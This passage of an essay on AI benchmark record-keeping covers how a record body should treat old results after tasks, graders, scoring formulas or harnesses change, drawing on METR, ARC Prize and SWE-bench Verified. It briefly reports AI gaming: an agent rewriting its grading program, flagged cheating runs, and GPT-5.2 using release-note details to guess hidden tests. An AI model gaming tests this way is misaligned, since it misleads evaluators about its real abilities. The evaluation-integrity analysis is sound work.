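| New scoring formula | The same answers now produce a different number |

### Running an old system again

An evaluator can often run an old AI system on the changed test and find out how it would have done, because a model's weights don't change over time. This is the main advantage AI record-keeping has over sport. Uwe Hohn could not have repeated his 1984 javelin throw with the 1986 javelin at the same age and strength.

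The advantage can disappear when a developer withdraws a model. In January 2026, METR (2026) revised the tasks it uses to estimate time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert needs for a task that the model would complete half the time. METR had published horizons for 33 models and re-estimated only 14. Some of the others were no longer available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the harness, and others had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. METR had run o1-preview and an early GPT-4 on the new tasks just before OpenAI withdrew the models.

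When a benchmark's tasks leak, newer models can no longer take the test fairly, because they may have trained on the answers. A model whose training ended before the leak can't have learned the answers from it, so it can safely repeat the test as long as it has no web access. The old results may be the only trustworthy ones on the list, so the body should keep them and stop accepting new claims.

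### Four questions

A record body can decide what to do with each old result by asking four questions in order.

1. Was the result valid under the rules of its day? If not, void it.
2. Does the changed test still measure the same thing? If not, separate the old result from the new ones.
3. Can the body remove the effect of the change? If stored outputs are enough, re-score the result. If not, re-run the system.
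4. If the body can't remove the effect, did it help or hurt all entrants about equally? If so, keep the result with a note. If it favoured some of them, separate the results.

The second question needs the most judgement. Adding similar tasks to a coding test leaves it much the same, but adding web search to a test of recall changes what it measures. The body can also run several systems on both versions and check whether they rank in the same order. Matching rankings are weaker evidence than they look, because large models tend to beat small ones on almost any test, so two tests can rank models similarly while measuring different abilities. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed scores from a large public leaderboard and found that the main factor behind them seemed to be model size. Comparing models of similar strength is more informative.

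The body can't answer any of these questions unless it knows what changed. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave Anthropic's Fable 5.1 a score of 87.8% on Epoch AI's FrontierMath. TNW reports that the figure later dropped to 78% and then settled at 83%. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the model checkpoint, the harness and the run, but the first drop was almost ten points.

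If the answer key was wrong, every model needs re-scoring. If the harness changed, Fable 5.1 needs a fair run in the harness that the other models used. If the difference was luck, OpenAI should average several runs. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI suggested requiring companies to explain what changed when they revise a published figure, and a record body should refuse any correction that comes without that explanation.

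### When stored outputs are enough

Re-scoring is the cheapest remedy, and it works even for models that no longer exist. In March 2026, METR (2026) described a mistake in its own scoring formula. METR estimates the chance p that a model completes a task as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's software picks the h and β that best fit the model's passes and failures. By mistake, it also included a penalty on large values of β, which made all the curves too shallow.

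A shallower curve gives a strong model a longer horizon. Suppose a model completes 80% of four-hour tasks. If the slope, β, is 2, its success rate falls to 50% at eight hours, but if β is 1, it falls to 50% at 16 hours. To remove the penalty, METR only had to repeat the calculation on stored results. Recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, with smaller changes for earlier models.

The body should not keep a score inflated by a calculation error, because the system never achieved it and every later claimant would have to beat it. A developer could still reasonably complain about losing a record this way, since it did nothing wrong and may have stopped trying to improve a score it thought was safe. The body should show the old figure beside the corrected one and list the developer as the record holder for the period before the correction.

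Corrected answer keys need the same treatment, with one extra precaution. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and the model got 49 right. Several of the 49 were first marked wrong because of errors in the human solutions.

People tend to look for errors in an answer key where the best model disagrees with it. They have less reason to check an answer that matches the key, even though both could be wrong. If they correct only the best model's score, they may also miss a weaker model that gave the same right answer months earlier. On a 50-question test, three such corrections add six percentage points to a score. The body should therefore re-mark every system's stored answers with the new key, including those of systems that will lose points, and have someone check a sample of questions where every system's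 answer matched the key.

A closed loophole is harder to handle because the body has to find out which systems used it. For new results, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how language models, keyword searches and people flag runs for possible cheating, and how several human reviewers then decide whether to change the scores. The body could search its old transcripts the same way.

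An agent that rewrote the grading program never did the task, so its developer can't defend the score by saying that no rule prohibited the shortcut. That argument is much better for a system that did the task by a method the body later banned, such as looking up precomputed results. That system's score should stay on a closed list. The IAAF should have done the same with Seppo Räty's throw with a rough-tailed javelin.

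Stored results can also help assess a suspected leak. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so METR recalculated the horizons without them. Most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a few research-engineering tasks.

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at similar optimisation tasks elsewhere. METR therefore thought the high scores were probably legitimate and that the drop when public tasks were excluded showed how much a few tasks can affect a horizon. It is sensible to keep the 12-hour figure and note the private-only figure beside it, rather than void the result, because training on the public tasks is only suspected.

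### When systems have to run again

Stored answers can't be used to score a system on tasks it never attempted. METR's January revision added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. For 13 of the updated tasks, only the estimate of how long people take changed. Old results on those 13 and on the 102 unchanged tasks could in principle still count, but they cover only about half of the new set.

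METR ran models again on the new tasks. For seven of them it published both horizons side by side.

| Model | Old tasks (minutes) | New tasks (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (version 0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

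The seven models are in the same order on both sets, so a record list would have had the same holder at every stage. But progress appeared faster after the change, because the older models' results fell and the newer models' results rose. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131.

METR had also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. That could have made it impossible to tell whether the tasks or the software had changed the results, so METR ran a few models in every combination of the two. These are the horizons for OpenAI's o3.

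| Software | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Vivaria | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |
| Inspect | 78 minutes | 119 minutes |

The new tasks raised o3's horizon with either software. Changing the software made almost no difference on the new tasks, but o3 did significantly better with Vivaria on the old ones. METR concluded that the software explained a relatively small share of the changes. ARC Prize could make a similar comparison between its two harnesses by filling in the missing score for GPT-5.6 Sol.

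Re-running can be unfair to the record holder even if the new test is no harder. The record probably includes some good luck, so the holder's second score will tend to be lower. The body should re-run every system within the margin of the record and average several runs of each. The old result should stay on the closed list whatever the new scores are.

A more practical objection is the cost of repeating tests. After ARC Prize rewrote its instructions, it didn't repeat six tests because doing so would have cost about $40,000. The body should pay for the new runs, since it chose to change the test, and it can save money by leaving out systems that have no chance of holding the record. If it still can't afford the runs, it should go to the fourth question as though the models had been withdrawn, and print a note or open a new list.

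### When old and new results need separate lists

Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 61 on its general index, five points behind Fable 5.1, just before replacing the index with version 4.2. TNW reports that the firm added harder tasks and more private test sets to prevent gaming. Since the index combines scores from several tests, changing the tests changes what the total measures, so a model that scores 55 on version 4.2 could be better than one that scored 61 on the previous version.

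The two versions therefore need separate lists. Artificial Analysis can rerun current models for the new list, while scores for withdrawn models should stay on the old one, with the version number beside them. This is hard on a developer that has just taken the lead, because the old list may close only a few days later. But the developer permanently keeps the final record on that list, and keeping an easier test open for its benefit would make the list less useful to everyone else.

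Whoever picks the new tasks can influence which model leads the new list. METR admits that it updated its tasks without rigid selection criteria, and thinks the new ones probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. A record body should publish its selection rule and finalize the tasks before it runs any current model on them.

Sometimes a benchmark's tasks stay the same, but people discover that the results were misleading. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on this coding benchmark in February. Its engineers audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the model o3 did not consistently solve them in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). Many of these had tests that rejected correct repairs, for example because the repair didn't use a function name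 that the instructions never mentioned.

If nobody could legitimately solve those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best reported score was already 80.9%. (The audit doesn't show that 59.4% of the whole benchmark is faulty, because OpenAI deliberately picked tasks that had caused trouble.)

A body could fix the faulty tests or drop the affected tasks, then re-score the stored repairs. Those steps couldn't fix the other problem, contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task. Each could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the exact code change and the line numbers.

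OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the benchmark's best score had risen in the previous six months. GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them legitimately, but in one case its reasoning included details from the software's release notes that helped it guess what the hidden tests checked for.

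Re-running a model doesn't remove what it learned in training, and nobody knows how much each model benefited from it. Under the fourth question, the body should close the list to new records and leave the old results visible with a warning. This is unfair to any developer that kept the tasks out of its training data, because its score gets the same warning as the others. If the developer can show dated evidence of what it trained on, the body should add that to the entry. But the body can't keep the list open just because one entrant was honest.

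OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it shouldn't decide when a record list closes. Its evidence is still persuasive, partly because it published the exchanges and included its own model. It recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but it has also estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. A body that moves to a new benchmark should audit a random sample of the tasks before ratifying any record on it.

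### When a note is enough

Epoch AI has kept SWE-bench Verified on its site but labels it "Flawed". On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI also reports a significant harness upgrade in February 2026 and explains that it uses only the 484 tasks that work on its own systems. This is reasonable for a research hub, whose readers may want a long series of results. A record list would need more, because the contamination affects some models more than others and a new harness can change coding scores by more than 10%.

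A record body should rely on a note only if the change affects everyone about equally and its likely effect is smaller than the margin needed for a new record. Replacing two ambiguous questions out of 500 would qualify. People often copy a score without its note, and this limit keeps the copied score from being badly wrong.

The note should also name the results it applies to. ARC Prize warns that some previously verified submissions may not meet its current criteria, but doesn't say which ones. METR more specifically warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on its January task set. Horizons measured on a later task set would belong on a separate list, since the same model could have different horizons on the two sets.

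With these alternatives available, a body should rarely have to void a result. It should do so when the entrant broke the rules in force at the time and re-scoring can't remove the effect, as when an entrant used undeclared human help throughout a run. This policy does keep misleading results when the old rules were bad, but it keeps them on closed or labelled lists, where they can't block new claims. Developers would have little reason to follow the current rules if the body could later delete a result for breaking rules that didn't exist yet.

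### Linking an old scale to a new one

If a body can run some old systems on both tests, it can estimate how the rest would have done. METR's seven models are enough for a small example. Plotting their horizons on logarithmic scales and fitting a straight line gives

new horizon ≈ 0.35 × (old horizon)^1.26

with both horizons in minutes. In January, METR had not re-estimated xAI's Grok 4, whose old horizon was 109 minutes. The formula gives it a new one of about 130 minutes.

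The estimate is very rough. The formula predicts about 440 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which got 320, and about 170 for GPT-5, which got 214. With that much scatter among only seven models, a 95% range for Grok 4 runs from about 60 to 265 minutes. More linking models would narrow the range somewhat, but if they were equally scattered, it would still span at least a factor of about 1.7 in each direction. Some models suit one set of tasks better than the other, which no formula can correct for.

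The method fails badly when few old systems are left. Suppose METR had been able to re-run only Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.5. Their horizons rose by 7% and 11%, so a line through those two points would make the two task sets look almost equivalent. It would predict a new horizon of about 9 minutes for the 1106 version of GPT-4, but the actual figure was 3.6. Because a line fits any two points exactly, METR could not have detected the error from scatter around the line.

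Linking models should therefore cover the whole range of the scale, especially because equal steps on it may not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly all the same difficulty for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A straight line fitted to models at one end of the scale could therefore be quite wrong at the other.

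METR did not convert the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It plotted them with the new ones, marked them as old, and got a doubling time of about 196 days, the same as before. Mixing old and new horizons is acceptable for a trend covering more than six years, in which horizons grew enormously, but it would not be acceptable for deciding between two models whose horizons differ by 20%.

A record body should never use a converted score to award or uphold a record, because the conversion may have favored the claimant by chance. It can use converted scores to set the opening standard on a new list when the old record holder is no longer available. If the holder is still available, the body should run it on the new benchmark and use the actual score.

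Open-weight models are particularly useful for linking because nobody can withdraw a copy that an evaluator has already downloaded. They are usually some months behind the best commercial models, so the body also needs a few commercial models for the top of the scale. It should ask developers for at least 30 days' notice before they withdraw a record-holding model, so that it can run the model on any new tasks that are ready.

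### What to log now

A body can't know which part of a benchmark will turn out to be wrong, so it has to keep enough to repeat each step of the scoring.

| Keep for every result | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Full answers or transcripts for every attempt | Re-marking after a wrong key or loophole |
| Pass or fail for each attempt at each task | A new scoring formula; scores without suspect tasks |
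| Version of each task, answer key and grader | Finding every result that a correction affects |
| Harness code, settings and server limits | Repeating the run; judging whether a new harness matters |
| Exact model version and access to a frozen copy | Re-running; linking to a new scale |
| End date of training data and date each task became public | Separating results from before and after a leak |
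| Every human attempt, including failures | Correcting the human baseline |

ARC Prize already publishes model outputs, running times, costs and individual task scores for the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. METR publishes its data and analysis code, so outsiders can check its time horizon estimates. For private tasks, the body should store the same material securely and publish only what doesn't reveal the questions.

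Evaluators can easily overlook the human attempts behind a task's length, which METR normally sets from the times of people who finished the task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that taking failed human attempts into account raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47% but changes the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler had not tested this and had to ask METR for the data. A body should therefore also identify each person by a code number and record which tasks they attempted and how experienced they were.
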